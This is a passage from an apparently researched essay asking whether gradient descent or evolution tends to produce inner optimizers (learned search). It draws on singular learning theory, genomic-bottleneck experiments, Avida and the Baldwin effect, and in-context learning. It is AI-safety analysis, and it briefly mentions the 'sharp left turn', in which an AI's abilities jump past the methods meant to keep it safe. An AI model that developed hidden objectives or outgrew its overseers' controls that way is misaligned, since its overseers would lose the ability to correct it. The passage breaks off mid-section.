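One of their examples is a machine that detects whether a string contains the letter A. It has six rules, and there are 30 ways to misread a single entry. They ran it for two steps on all six strings of one or two letters made from A and B. On their own, 24 of the 30 misreadings never affected the answer. For instance, once the machine has found an A, it makes no difference what it writes on the tape. Two combinations of the remaining six also had no effect at this level of approximation, so the loss curved upward in only four of the 30 directions. If all 30 had affected the answer independently, λ would have been 15.

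When two programs always give the same answers, an ideal Bayesian learner with enough data favours the one with the lower λ. λ therefore gives a precise sense in which one algorithm can be simpler than another that computes the same function. Murfet and Troiani compared two machines that detect an A, but only in one direction, where the curvature was the same for both. They did not compare a search with a table.

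Their results also suggest that a longer program can sometimes have the advantage. Suppose that the computer can misread entries in *d* ways, and that the program still gives the right answers after any *C* errors. Then

$$\lambda \le \frac{d}{2(C+1)}$$

For the 24 harmless changes above, the machine can correct one error, which lowers the limit from 12 to 6. A program with backup parts takes longer to describe but may tolerate more errors. Murfet and Troiani caution that this limit covers only the errors one has chosen to allow. Adding rules creates more ways to go wrong, and the backup parts can also fail.

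The value of λ depends on how the computer runs the program. Murfet and Troiani imagine a computer that recognizes part of a program and looks up its result instead of carrying out the steps. The structure of that part would then have no effect on λ. Similarly, a search might have a low λ as a Turing machine, which uses the same rules at every step, and a high λ in a feedforward network, which needs a new copy of the rules for each step.

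The same researchers have also connected λ to description length. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, consider the probability *M* that a general-purpose computer running random programs prints a given set of data. The quantity −log *M* acts as a description length, since data with short programs have a high *M*. For *n* independent examples, they prove under certain technical conditions that

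$$-\log M \le nL + \lambda \log n + \text{smaller terms}$$

where *L* is the average loss of the best weights on the examples. Roughly speaking, λ log *n* is the cost of specifying the weights precisely enough. For a λ of 10 and 1,000 examples, it comes to about 100 bits. They prove this by constructing a program that chooses weights at random, a little more precisely at each step, and uses them to generate the data.

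This is only an upper bound. If a network can fit the data with a low λ, the data have a short description. The compression argument depends on the converse, that a short program has a low λ once a network implements it, and the theorem does not show this. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) makes the connection easier to test on real networks. It proves that one can encode the data by describing the weights and then the remaining errors, with an extra length that depends on λ. It also compares estimates of λ with how far practical methods can compress a network.

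In at least one clear case, a general method replaced stored answers. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) describes a small transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap around after 112. It trained on about 30% of the possible pairs. At first it memorized these and did no better than chance on the rest. Much later, when its training loss was already almost at its minimum, it began to get the other pairs right. By then it had learned to represent the numbers as positions on a circle and to add them by adding angles.

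Furman suggests that training in general may find simple programs built from reusable parts, but acknowledges that the evidence does not show a consistent bias toward simplicity. The network's method for adding numbers is also not much like a search. It scores all 113 possible answers and returns the best, but classifiers generally do this, and Hubinger and colleagues do not regard an ordinary image classifier as an optimizer. So the example supports the idea that training can favour compact methods over stored answers, but not that it favours search over other compact methods.

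### Measuring the weight space of a search

To find out whether a search is simple for a network, researchers would need to compare networks that share an architecture and compute the same function in different ways. They could train one network to reproduce the path-finder's markings at each step, and another to retrieve stored routes. They could then estimate λ for each, or use Scherlis and Belrose's method to estimate the volume of weight space in which each network keeps behaving the same way.

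Measuring the region around one path-finder and one table would not be enough, because many different arrangements of the weights can implement the same algorithm. If the region around a path-finder were a thousand times larger than the region around a table, but there were a million times as many table regions, tables would still take up a thousand times as much space in total. The method of Pakman and colleagues, which estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, could in principle be used to estimate how many implement a search. It would need an automatic way to recognize a search, such as checking whether the path-finder's markings appear in the network's internal activity.

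Researchers could repeat these measurements with longer mazes and different architectures. If the compression argument is right, networks that search should take up a growing share of the space as the number and size of the mazes increase. If the extra weights needed for loops matter more, that share should fall as the routes get longer, except in architectures that reuse weights. Gradient descent may not find solutions in proportion to their volume, so researchers would also have to train many networks on the same mazes and count how many search.

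## Does building a brain from a small genome favour inner search more than training weights directly?

Gradient descent adjusts every weight of a network directly, whereas evolution changes DNA, which affects a brain's synapses (the connections between its neurons) only by guiding how the brain grows. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel. A genome is too short to describe a large brain connection by connection, so evolution needs compact descriptions. They suggest that this might favour inner optimizers, because a search can be a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. If they are right, the existence of animals that plan is weaker evidence that gradient descent, which has no such funnel, will also produce inner optimizers.

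### Too many connections to list

The human genome has about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, giving the genome a total of about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. Recording one bit per synapse, such as whether it is strong or weak, would take about 17,000 genomes.

A full wiring list would also have to include the target neuron of each synapse. Identifying one of 10<sup>10</sup> neurons takes about 33 bits, so the list would need 3.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or 550,000 genomes. Published estimates are similar. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the gap at five to six orders of magnitude for the human cortex, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts it at six or more for the brain.

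Small nervous systems don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a wiring table with one bit for every pair would take about 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million.

The human genome is too small to list the brain's wiring, but that does not mean the brain must plan. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" takes a few words and can wire a grid of any size, but the grid does no planning. Experience can also fill in details that the genome leaves out.

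The genome is small only in comparison with the brain. If 1% of it described behaviour, that would be 60 million bits. The general maze-solving program in the previous section took about 4,000 bits, so there would be room for 15,000 rules of thumb of the same length. A genome could therefore encode a large collection of rules and no search.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, called the funnel the "genomic bottleneck" and argued that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome encodes, not from clever learning. Spiders can build webs soon after birth, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* describes newly hatched turtles heading out to sea. The genome encodes the wiring for both behaviours, and a fixed set of rules might be enough to produce either.

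### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador tested the idea on artificial networks. They gave every neuron a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecules that help growing nerve fibres find their targets. A small "genomic" network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the weights of the much larger network that does the task.

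Training alternates between the two networks. The large one trains briefly on the task, and the small one then learns to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it can. Its approximation becomes the large network's starting point in the next round. For handwritten digits, the researchers ran 500 rounds. They then tested the large network with its generated weights, before any further training:

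| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score with generated weights | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. On the video game BeamRider, a network of 3.3 million weights played almost as well as a trained one after 492-fold compression, and still played very well at about 3,500-fold. A network controlling a simulated cheetah running forward did nearly as well as a trained one after 4.9-fold compression, and somewhat worse with more compression.

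Compression sometimes led to more general solutions. With ordinary training, the cheetah often moved by tumbling on its head or sliding on its back. With generated weights, it ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger. The network for photographs was also a good starting point for learning to read house numbers, but the network for digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than a network with random weights.

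Shuvaev and colleagues did not look for search in these networks, and their results can be explained without it. In the digit network, compression seemed to replace filters tuned to particular digits with filters that resemble general edge detectors. Reusable parts like these make a network compact without comparing options.

A newer experiment shows one way a funnel could help a search. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, trained networks to read a stream of 0s and 1s and report whether the last *n* digits contained an odd number of 1s. They started with *n* = 2 and added a module for each longer span. They copied the same internal wiring into every module, and either trained the links between modules directly or had a small network generate them.

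With 80 neurons per module, each link between modules has 6,400 weights. Getting from *n* = 2 to *n* = 40 takes 38 links, so direct training must set 243,200 weights. With the generating network, the number of trained parameters hardly grew as *n* increased. The generated links were also much more alike, with average correlations between modules of 0.67 to 0.90, against 0.05 to 0.14 for direct training.

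In a network without loops, the path-finder from the previous section needs 16 copies of its marking step. If a genome can specify the step once and repeat it, the other 15 copies add almost nothing to the genome's length. Building the network from a small genome could therefore make a search much easier to specify, even without loops.

But the same saving applies to any repetitive method, and telling odd from even does not require a search. Hamidi and colleagues left the question of how their networks work for later research. They also found that some generating networks took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting weights, so a compact description can be hard to find even when it exists.

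### Selecting for the ability to learn

The networks of Shuvaev and colleagues started with high scores but learned no faster than others. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, found the opposite pattern. In their simulated evolution, each network's genotype was its complete set of starting weights, so the weights were not compressed into a smaller genome.

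In one experiment, networks learned facts such as "a canary can fly". In each generation, 100 networks trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and the three that performed best afterwards became parents. Their offspring inherited the parents' pre-training weights, with small random changes. Selection therefore acted on how well a network could learn, and offspring inherited nothing their parents had learned.

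After 4,000 generations, a network needed 148 epochs of training to reach the target score, compared with 1,597 for a network that had not evolved. Before training, however, the evolved networks did no better than unevolved ones. In a second task, balancing a pole, the evolved networks kept the pole up before training for an average of 5 time steps out of a possible 1,000, compared with 7 for unevolved networks.

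The journal *eLife* judged the evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that alternate brief training with random changes, without selection, to show how much selection contributes. Another pointed out that earlier researchers had used very similar algorithms, and suspected that the results depend heavily on the settings.

If the result holds up, an outer search can produce fast learners without a funnel, provided that it scores them after they have learned. The result would not show that an outer search can invent a learning method, because Midler and Vazquez supplied gradient descent and evolved only the starting weights. Shuvaev and colleagues also supplied gradient descent, for both of their networks.

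### Is a genome more like weights or like code?

A different objection is that this comparison matches the wrong things. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, makes this case in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He argues that a genome corresponds to the code that trains a network, learning within a lifetime to training, an adult to the trained network, and evolution to the engineers who write the code.

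Byrnes bases this partly on the same arithmetic. A genome of less than a gigabyte cannot hold what an adult knows, so people must learn nearly all of it. He accepts that animals are born with impressive instincts, but he does not count these as knowledge, by which he means a web of connected concepts. On his account, the funnel favours brains that learn because evolution cannot build the knowledge in.

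A network's weights can store knowledge directly. Suppose training rewards a network for answering questions about a biology textbook that it can consult during the test. It could succeed by learning from the book as it reads or by already knowing the contents. The more it knows at the start, the less it gains from being able to learn. Byrnes therefore doubts that training would readily produce a network that both starts with extensive knowledge and can keep expanding it without further training.

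Quintin Pope makes a related argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities jump and the methods for keeping it safe stop working. Pope describes the brain as an inner optimizer that evolution set up with its own training signals, reward and prediction error. If a brain updates twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation. Evolution then changes the genome slightly, and the next brain starts learning again.

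Pope does not find it surprising that people care about things other than how many descendants they will have, because none of the brain's training signals measures this. He treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs of nearly the same system, rather than as one system trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one. A person who grows up in a city learns from rewards received there, and different training naturally leads to different behaviour.

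On this view, human goals are evidence about what a learning process does with a given set of rewards, but they do not show that training a network will produce an unintended inner optimizer. Pope thinks learning within a lifetime is a better guide to AI than evolution, though he considers that a very low bar.

Much depends on where human planning comes from. Byrnes thinks the brain has a built-in learning algorithm that constructs a model of the world and takes foresighted actions. If the genome specifies planning, then planning resembles the look-ahead that programmers write into a chess program, and is little evidence of what training would discover. But Byrnes also thinks that a brain can learn a chain of reasoning in the same way as it learns a sequence of actions. To the extent that people learn to plan, a lifetime of learning has produced an inner search, and Byrnes himself compares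 a lifetime of learning to training. His argument would then make humans a more relevant precedent for inner optimizers, though the outer score would be built-in rewards rather than reproduction.

### The case for comparing weights with the genome

Some readers of Byrnes's essay defended the original comparison by pointing to GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Given a few examples of a new task in its prompt, GPT-3 could often do the task without any change to its weights. Researchers call this learning in context. Gradient descent produced this ability without anyone programming it, much as evolution produced brains that learn. The two proposals match the parts as follows:

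| In biology | Byrnes | His critics |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Engineers | Gradient descent |
| Genome | Training code | Weights |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training | Learning in context |

Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, shapes a network's large-scale structure much as evolution shapes the brain's. The commenter also thought future networks might change their own weights while running, which would make the inner process more like a brain's learning.

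Byrnes accepted that GPT-3 learned something from its prompt, but did not think it could keep building on what it learned. GPT-3 could take in only a limited amount of text at once, and learning anything beyond that required changing the weights. Models can now take in far more text, so this limit is less severe than it was in 2021. Byrnes still considers human evolution a poor analogy for AGI in the later essay *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*.

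The critics' comparison identifies a real similarity, but the balance between inherited and learned information is reversed in language models. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, about 270 times as much as the human genome. People inherit little information and learn a great deal, whereas a language model starts each conversation with a great deal of stored knowledge and gains comparatively little from it. Learning in context therefore shows that gradient descent can produce a learner, but the reason cannot be that the weights had too little room for knowledge.

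Animals also inherit more than genes. Pope thinks humans advanced so quickly because culture let them pass on what they had learned, which death had previously erased. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that many species have found ways around the genetic bottleneck, and gives beaver dams as an example. On this view, it would be surprising if evolution had left such a large advantage unused until humans. The genome's 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits may therefore understate what each generation receives.

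Some searches in machine learning resemble the evolution of a genome more closely. Hubinger and colleagues expected a funnel to appear when an outer search designs architectures, because the outer search has to learn one method of creating them that works for many problems. A commenter on Byrnes's essay cited an evolutionary search by Co-Reyes and co-workers (2021), which rediscovered a known method of reinforcement learning. Byrnes calculated that the search contributed at most 104 bits. People wrote the thousands of lines of code around it and made sure that the known method was among the options.

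A genome can therefore be too small to encode a search. The 4,000-bit maze program would not fit into 104 bits unless the surrounding code already supplied most of it. The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, but large enough to encode many complicated programs.

### Repeated parts and written reasoning

Weight sharing gives some ordinary networks part of the funnel's effect. Many image networks slide a small filter across the picture, using the same weights at every position. On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a five-by-five filter fits in 576 positions, so sharing reduces the number of weights from 14,400 to 25. Hubinger and colleagues list weight sharing among the constraints that make a network favour simple solutions. But engineers decide in advance which parts of these networks repeat, whereas an outer search over genomes can discover useful repetitions.

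Researchers have found some of the clearest signs of learned search in recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step. But designers can still give that step as many separate weights as they choose.

A network's size also limits how much it can memorize. Suppose the model with 100 billion weights trains on 10 trillion tokens of text, each carrying 4 bits of information after good compression. The text then contains 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, 25 times as much as the weights can hold. The model cannot store all of it, so it does better if it learns general patterns. Hubinger and colleagues expect limited size to favour compressed policies for this reason. But the model still has 200 gigabytes for facts and rules of thumb, so the pressure to compress any one skill may be weak.

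A language model that writes out its reasoning also reuses its weights, so it could learn a step such as "check this answer and try another if it fails" once and then repeat it hundreds of times. Writing 10,000 tokens before an answer is a little like a lifetime of learning in that many inner steps happen before the outer search makes its next change. But the brain's 1.2 billion updates leave lasting changes in its synapses, while the written steps normally change the weights only if training later uses them.

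Written reasoning makes a long search practical, but it does not reduce the space available for stored answers. A model can therefore recall the answers to familiar problems and search only when it has no suitable answer stored.

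## Can small steps reach an inner optimizer?

An outer search may never produce a particular search procedure, even if that procedure is simple and scores well. Evolution and gradient descent both build on what they already have, so most changes have to help, or at least do little harm, when they happen. But a search procedure may be useless until nearly all of its parts work. For instance, the path-finder from the maze example would return no route if it could mark squares and detect the exit but not trace its way back.

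Srivastava and colleagues define the reachability of a genotype as the probability that a population starting from a given genotype arrives at it by moving repeatedly to fitter neighbours. Suppose ten mutations separate a population from a path-finder. If each mutation raises fitness regardless of which others are present, the population can acquire them in any of 10!, or about 3.6 million, orders. If fitness doesn't improve until all ten are present, there is no order in which every mutation raises fitness.

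### Drifting into position

Neutral mutations offer a way around this problem. In 1998 Walter Fontana and Peter Schuster simulated about 1,000 RNA molecules of 76 letters evolving toward the cloverleaf structure of transfer RNA. Molecules with structures closer to the target copied themselves faster. The population reached the target after about 11 million copies. After a quick start, its average distance from the target stayed level for long periods and then suddenly fell.

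The sequences kept changing during the flat periods. Some improvements require several bonds to change together, as when one strand of a paired region slides along the other. A single mutation can trigger such a shift, but only in a sequence whose other letters already suit the new structure. The population has to drift to such a sequence first.

Fontana and Schuster also examined every single-base mutation of 2,199 sequences that fold into the cloverleaf. About 28% of the mutations left the structure unchanged, and the rest produced 141,907 other structures. Only about 20 of these turned up often enough to count as near the cloverleaf wherever the population was among the sequences that fold into it. One structure could also be near another without the reverse being true, because one mutation often destroys a whole paired region but rarely creates one.

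Andreas Wagner generalized the idea that neutral changes lead to innovation. The essay *How Does Evolution Escape Local Maxima?* explains his argument using the chemistry of a bacterium. The genotype is the set of reactions its enzymes can carry out, and the phenotype is the set of carbon sources it can live on. Sets of reactions with the same phenotype form large connected networks, which border the networks of most other phenotypes. A population can therefore drift a long way without losing fitness and reach most other phenotypes with a few changes that aren't neutral.

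The essay objects that this requires spare parts. If keeping unused enzymes takes energy, selection may remove them, leaving few neutral changes to make. Wagner answers that organisms need the extra parts in other environments. *E. coli* can live on more than 80 carbon sources, so many of its reactions are idle when it has only glucose. The essay questions whether this is enough, because selection would still remove any part that did not provide a net benefit on average across environments. A penalty on a network's weights raises the same difficulty.

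### Twenty-three populations out of fifty

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested how much intermediate rewards matter using Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. A program earned extra time by computing logical functions of two 32-bit strings. The hardest function, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever the two strings match. The only logical instruction was "not and", which a program must use at least five times to compute EQU. Computing one of the easiest functions doubled a program's processing time, while computing EQU multiplied it by 32.

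| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations needed rewards for some simpler functions, but no particular one was necessary. Those in the last row failed even though they tested more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded.

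The programs also had room to drift. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 35 of which did nothing, and 16 mutations could have turned it into a program that computes EQU. Any particular substitution happens in about 1 copy in 10,000, so the chance of 16 particular ones in the same copy is about 1 in 10<sup>64</sup>. Drift along a neutral network could collect them one at a time, but it would not favor the paths that lead to EQU, and selection would not keep the first mutations before the rest appeared.

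One lineage reached EQU in 111 steps, of which 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3% and may have spread along with helpful mutations that soon followed. But the last step before EQU destroyed the ability to compute a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed this mutation in the first program that computed EQU, the program could no longer compute EQU. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the function depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

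The researchers did not run the same test on the neutral steps, so it is unclear how many of the 48 mattered. The first program to compute EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those were also necessary for simpler functions. Selection for the simpler functions could therefore explain many of the 35, and neutral changes may have supplied some of the rest.

### Are neutral paths necessary?

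Artificial systems differ in how much neutrality their populations use. In *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming*, Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf (2022) studied six-instruction programs that compute a yes-or-no function of three inputs. There are 6.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> such programs but only 256 functions, and 73.8% of the sampled mutations were neutral. A search that accepted only neutral or helpful mutations often passed through long chains of neutral programs before it improved. Simple functions, which many programs compute, frequently served as stepping stones to complex ones.

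In *Tierra's missing neutrality*, Standish found the opposite in Tierra, an earlier world of self-copying programs. Many mutations in Tierra are neutral, yet among offspring that went on to reproduce, neutral variants were much rarer than expected by chance. Standish attributes this to parasites, programs that can copy themselves only near a host. They multiply until hosts are scarce, so a new parasite that is no better than its parent often has no host within reach. A model of RNA hosts and parasites showed the same shortage of neutral variants. A map can therefore contain large neutral networks that a population hardly uses, because competition depends on more than the phenotype.

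Manrubia, Seoane and Cuesta (2026), in *The Challenge of Scale in Molecular Adaptation*, ask whether adaptation needs long periods of neutral drift. They consider a 246-letter RNA that infects avocado trees. About 5 × 10<sup>41</sup> sequences are compatible with its structure. Even on generous assumptions, it has produced at most 10<sup>36</sup> sequences since land plants appeared, or about two in every million. Such molecules adapt anyway, so adaptation can't require exploring all the compatible sequences. Around 40% of mutations in natural RNA change its structure, so new structures are always close by.

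Their evidence from viruses supports the same conclusion. In populations of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, most sequences cluster around the most common one. The population produces almost every variant within one or two mutations of that sequence, including harmful ones that selection has not yet removed. It can therefore cross a small dip in fitness even when there is no neutral path around it.

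Trying every nearby variant works for short distances. A sequence of 246 letters has 738 single mutants and about 270,000 double mutants, which a large virus population can easily produce. But it has about 10<sup>22</sup> variants with ten mutations. If a search procedure needed ten new parts at once, even a virus would have trouble finding it this way. Manrubia and colleagues also think that populations rarely need the best solution. In their RNA model, the fastest copier among the common structures is only about 10% slower than the fastest of all.

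### How learning turns a needle into a hill

A system that can learn may make a distant solution easier for evolution to find. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) showed this in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* with a deliberately extreme example. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, which helps the organism only if all 20 are right. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, arrangements. An organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so without learning, selection can't favor partial solutions and evolution has to find the right arrangement by chance.

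Hinton and Nowlan let each gene take one of three forms. One form made a connection, one left it out, and the third put in a switch that the organism set during its lifetime. The population had 1,000 organisms, and each could try up to 1,000 random combinations of its switches. An organism that found the right network recognized it and stopped changing its switches. It passed on its genes but not the settings it had learned.

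At the start, half of the genes were switches, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. A single wrong gene ruined an organism's chances, and only about 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or three in 1,000, had none. With *k* switches, an organism without wrong genes finds the right network within 1,000 trials with probability

$$1 - (1 - 2^{-k})^{1000}$$

| Switches left to learning | Chance of success |
|---|---|
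| 20 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 3% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 5 | almost 100% |

With learning, each gene that changes from a learnable switch to the correct fixed setting improves an organism's prospects, so selection can reach the full solution gradually. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. The simulated population solved the problem with far fewer than a million organisms. Evolution without learning never solved it, partly because mating usually broke up a correct set of genes before it could spread.

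Fixing another gene helps less as fewer switches remain, because an organism with only a few switches soon finds the right settings anyway. Selection therefore does little to remove the last ones. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) later found that selection among individuals does not optimize the model's learning parameter.

The learner in this model is already close to an inner optimizer, since it tries options until one meets a criterion. Hinton and Nowlan built in both this search and the ability to recognize success, and they note that this ability must exist before the effect can begin. The model shows how an existing inner search can help evolution, but not how the search arises. Because the correct network is the same in every generation, evolution gradually replaces most of the learning with fixed connections. Hinton and Nowlan accept that learning offers little help of this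 kind when small genetic changes already improve fitness step by step.

### Learning to follow a trail

Learning has evolved in Avida. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) started with programs that could only reproduce and rewarded them for following a winding trail of nutrients. Some nutrients carried a number that meant "turn left" or "turn right", but the two numbers changed with every birth, so a program could not inherit their meaning. It had to discover it by trying a turn and seeing whether it stayed on the trail.

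The researchers ran 50 populations in each of four environments, which differed in how predictable the start of the trail was:

| Start of the trail | Reached the end by learning | Reached the end in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| First turn always right | 3 | 15 |
| First turn left, second right | 5 | 8 |
| Number of steps before the first turn shows its direction | 3 | 20 |
| Unpredictable | 0 | 0 |

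Learning would have helped in all four, but no population got past the first turn when the start was unpredictable. In the other three, programs could first evolve reflexes for the early part of the trail, such as moving, sensing and stepping back after a mistake. Programs that later evolved learning reused these reflexes. As with EQU, evolution needed earlier rewards for simpler abilities.

Most populations that reached the end never learned. They turned in the same direction at every turn signal and, if that took them off the trail, stepped back and tried the other. This strategy scored 78–84% of the maximum. Learning scored 97–99%, a modest gain, and often took longer to run. When Pontes and colleagues swapped the two numbers near the end of the trail, only 18 of 900 populations evolved the ability to learn the new meanings.

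In one lineage, a single mutation raised the score from 81% to 98% by making the program store the signal that had caused its errors. The instructions for storing a signal had been present for many generations without affecting the score, which makes this a neutral path of the kind Fontana and Schuster described. The resulting ability is at most a very small search. The program chooses between two turns, and its tendency to stay on the trail is built into its reactions rather than represented as a separate objective.

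*Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms* (Ferguson and Ofria, 2023) measured how the chance of evolving learning changes along a lineage. In a simpler version of the task, 16 of 200 populations evolved learning. The researchers took ancestors from four of the successful lineages, restarted evolution about 50 times from each, and counted how often learning evolved again.

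In each of the four lineages, a single step raised this probability by 36 to 64 percentage points. Two of these steps were neutral when they happened, one was harmful and one was beneficial. Learning itself appeared 8 to 91 steps later. No one could have told from the programs' fitness at the time how close they were to learning. Since the researchers chose mostly short lineages that had evolved learning, the jumps may be less typical of evolution in general.

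Progress could also disappear. In one lineage the probability rose above 50% and then fell to about 20%, because later mutations broke useful machinery that the program was not yet using. Eventually another neutral mutation raised the probability to 92%. Drift can assemble the parts of a learner before they are useful, but selection does not protect those parts until they become useful.

### Strengthening every part at once

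Because gradient descent changes all the weights at each step, it does not have to wait for one part of a search before it works on the next. Suppose that a mechanism has *k* parts with strengths *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w<sub>k</sub>*, and that its contribution *y* to the right answer is their product:

$$y = w_1 w_2 \cdots w_k, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial w_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} w_j$$

In the second formula, the effect of slightly strengthening one part equals the product of all the other parts' strengths. If every part works a little, strengthening any of them helps a little, and gradient descent strengthens them together. Evolution could use such small gains too, but it would need a separate mutation in each part, and drift might swamp the benefit.

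The gains become tiny when there are many weak parts. With a target of *y* = 1, a loss of (1 − *y*)<sup>2</sup>/2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the mechanism needs roughly this many steps to get halfway:

| Number of parts | Each starts at 0.1 | Each starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 230 | 55 |
| 5 | 33,000 | 250 |
| 10 | 1.25 billion | 3,200 |

If one part has a strength of exactly zero, gradient descent can still build it, because the other parts make it useful. But if two parts are at zero, strengthening any single part changes nothing, so every part's gradient is zero and the mechanism stays as it is. Evolution could escape this state by drift, as it did with the unused memory in Avida. A zero gradient can also protect unused machinery of the kind that mutation took apart in Ferguson and Ofria's experiment.

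Exact zeros are unusual in a network that starts with random weights. A part that is useless for searching may also already be useful for something else. Varied tasks could provide intermediate rewards like those in Lenski's experiment. If a training set has mazes of many lengths, a network that marks only the squares within two steps of the entrance can solve the shortest ones. Gradient descent could then extend the network's reach one step at a time.

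## What has been found inside systems selected only on their outputs?

Researchers have looked inside several trained networks for signs of search. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a network is an optimizer only if it has a set of options, a way of comparing them, and a represented objective that decides the comparison. Few experiments test for all three. The strongest evidence comes from a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, but researchers first studied networks that learn.

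### Learning inside a fixed network

In 2018, Jane Wang and co-workers used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on many small tasks, such as choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. They then froze the weights and gave the network new machines. It still learned to prefer the better one, because its internal activity carried over from one choice to the next and kept track of the results. Reinforcement learning had therefore produced a second learning process inside the network. This second process need not involve much search, since a running tally for each machine could be enough.

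Transformers can also learn from examples in their input. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) describes one way they might do this. In each of the paper's tasks, a hidden linear rule turned ten input numbers into one output. The transformer received ten solved examples and had to give the output for another input. Each task used a new random rule, so remembering old rules didn't help.

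An ordinary program could attempt this task with gradient descent. It would start with a rule whose weights are all zero and take one step to reduce the squared error on the *N* examples. Its prediction for the new input would then be

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{new}})$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* and *y<sub>i</sub>* are the input and output of example *i*, and η is the learning rate. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the rule is "double the number", and the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. With a learning rate of 0.4, the prediction for an input of 3 is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct.

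An attention layer in a transformer computes a similar sum. It compares the current item with each of the others and adds up information from them in proportion to how well they match. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that an attention layer without the softmax, which converts the match scores into shares of a total, can reproduce one step of gradient descent exactly. When they trained such a layer from scratch, its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step, even for inputs on a different scale from those in training, and its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the loss.

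According to *Context Collapse* (2026), later theoretical work found that each attention layer in a stack can perform one gradient step. A longer calculation therefore needs more layers, just as the path-finder needs more copies of its marking step.

Von Oswald and colleagues describe these transformers as mesa-optimizers, but the case is weak under the strict definition. The options would be all possible linear rules and the objective would be a low squared error, but the single attention layer never calculates the error of any rule. It calculates a weighted sum of the example outputs, which can also be described mathematically as a gradient step.

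The same equivalence works in reverse. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, review a classic result that any linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same outputs as simplified attention over its training examples. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, go further and describe whole networks, together with their training methods, as sets of nested optimization problems. This description may be useful for designing networks, but if every attention layer counts as an optimizer, the term no longer separates systems that plan from systems that only react.

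It is also unclear whether full transformers learn in this way. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments by Hill and co-workers in which transformers trained on similar tasks failed when the distribution of examples changed. A network that calculated the best-fitting rule exactly would have kept working. The errors were also related to statistical properties of the training data, which suggests memorization.

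Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate could fail such a test too. Suppose the examples above become 2 → 4 and 4 → 8. The rule is still "double the number", but one step with the same learning rate now gives "multiply by eight". Hill and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence against an exact fitting method, but weaker evidence against a few steps of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected their simplified layers to explain only a limited part of how transformers learn in context.

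### How many tasks does it take?

The variety of the training tasks can determine whether a network memorizes them or learns a general method. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences made from ten symbols. Before training, they generated *K* random tables, each giving the probability that any symbol follows any other. Every training sequence came from one of these tables.

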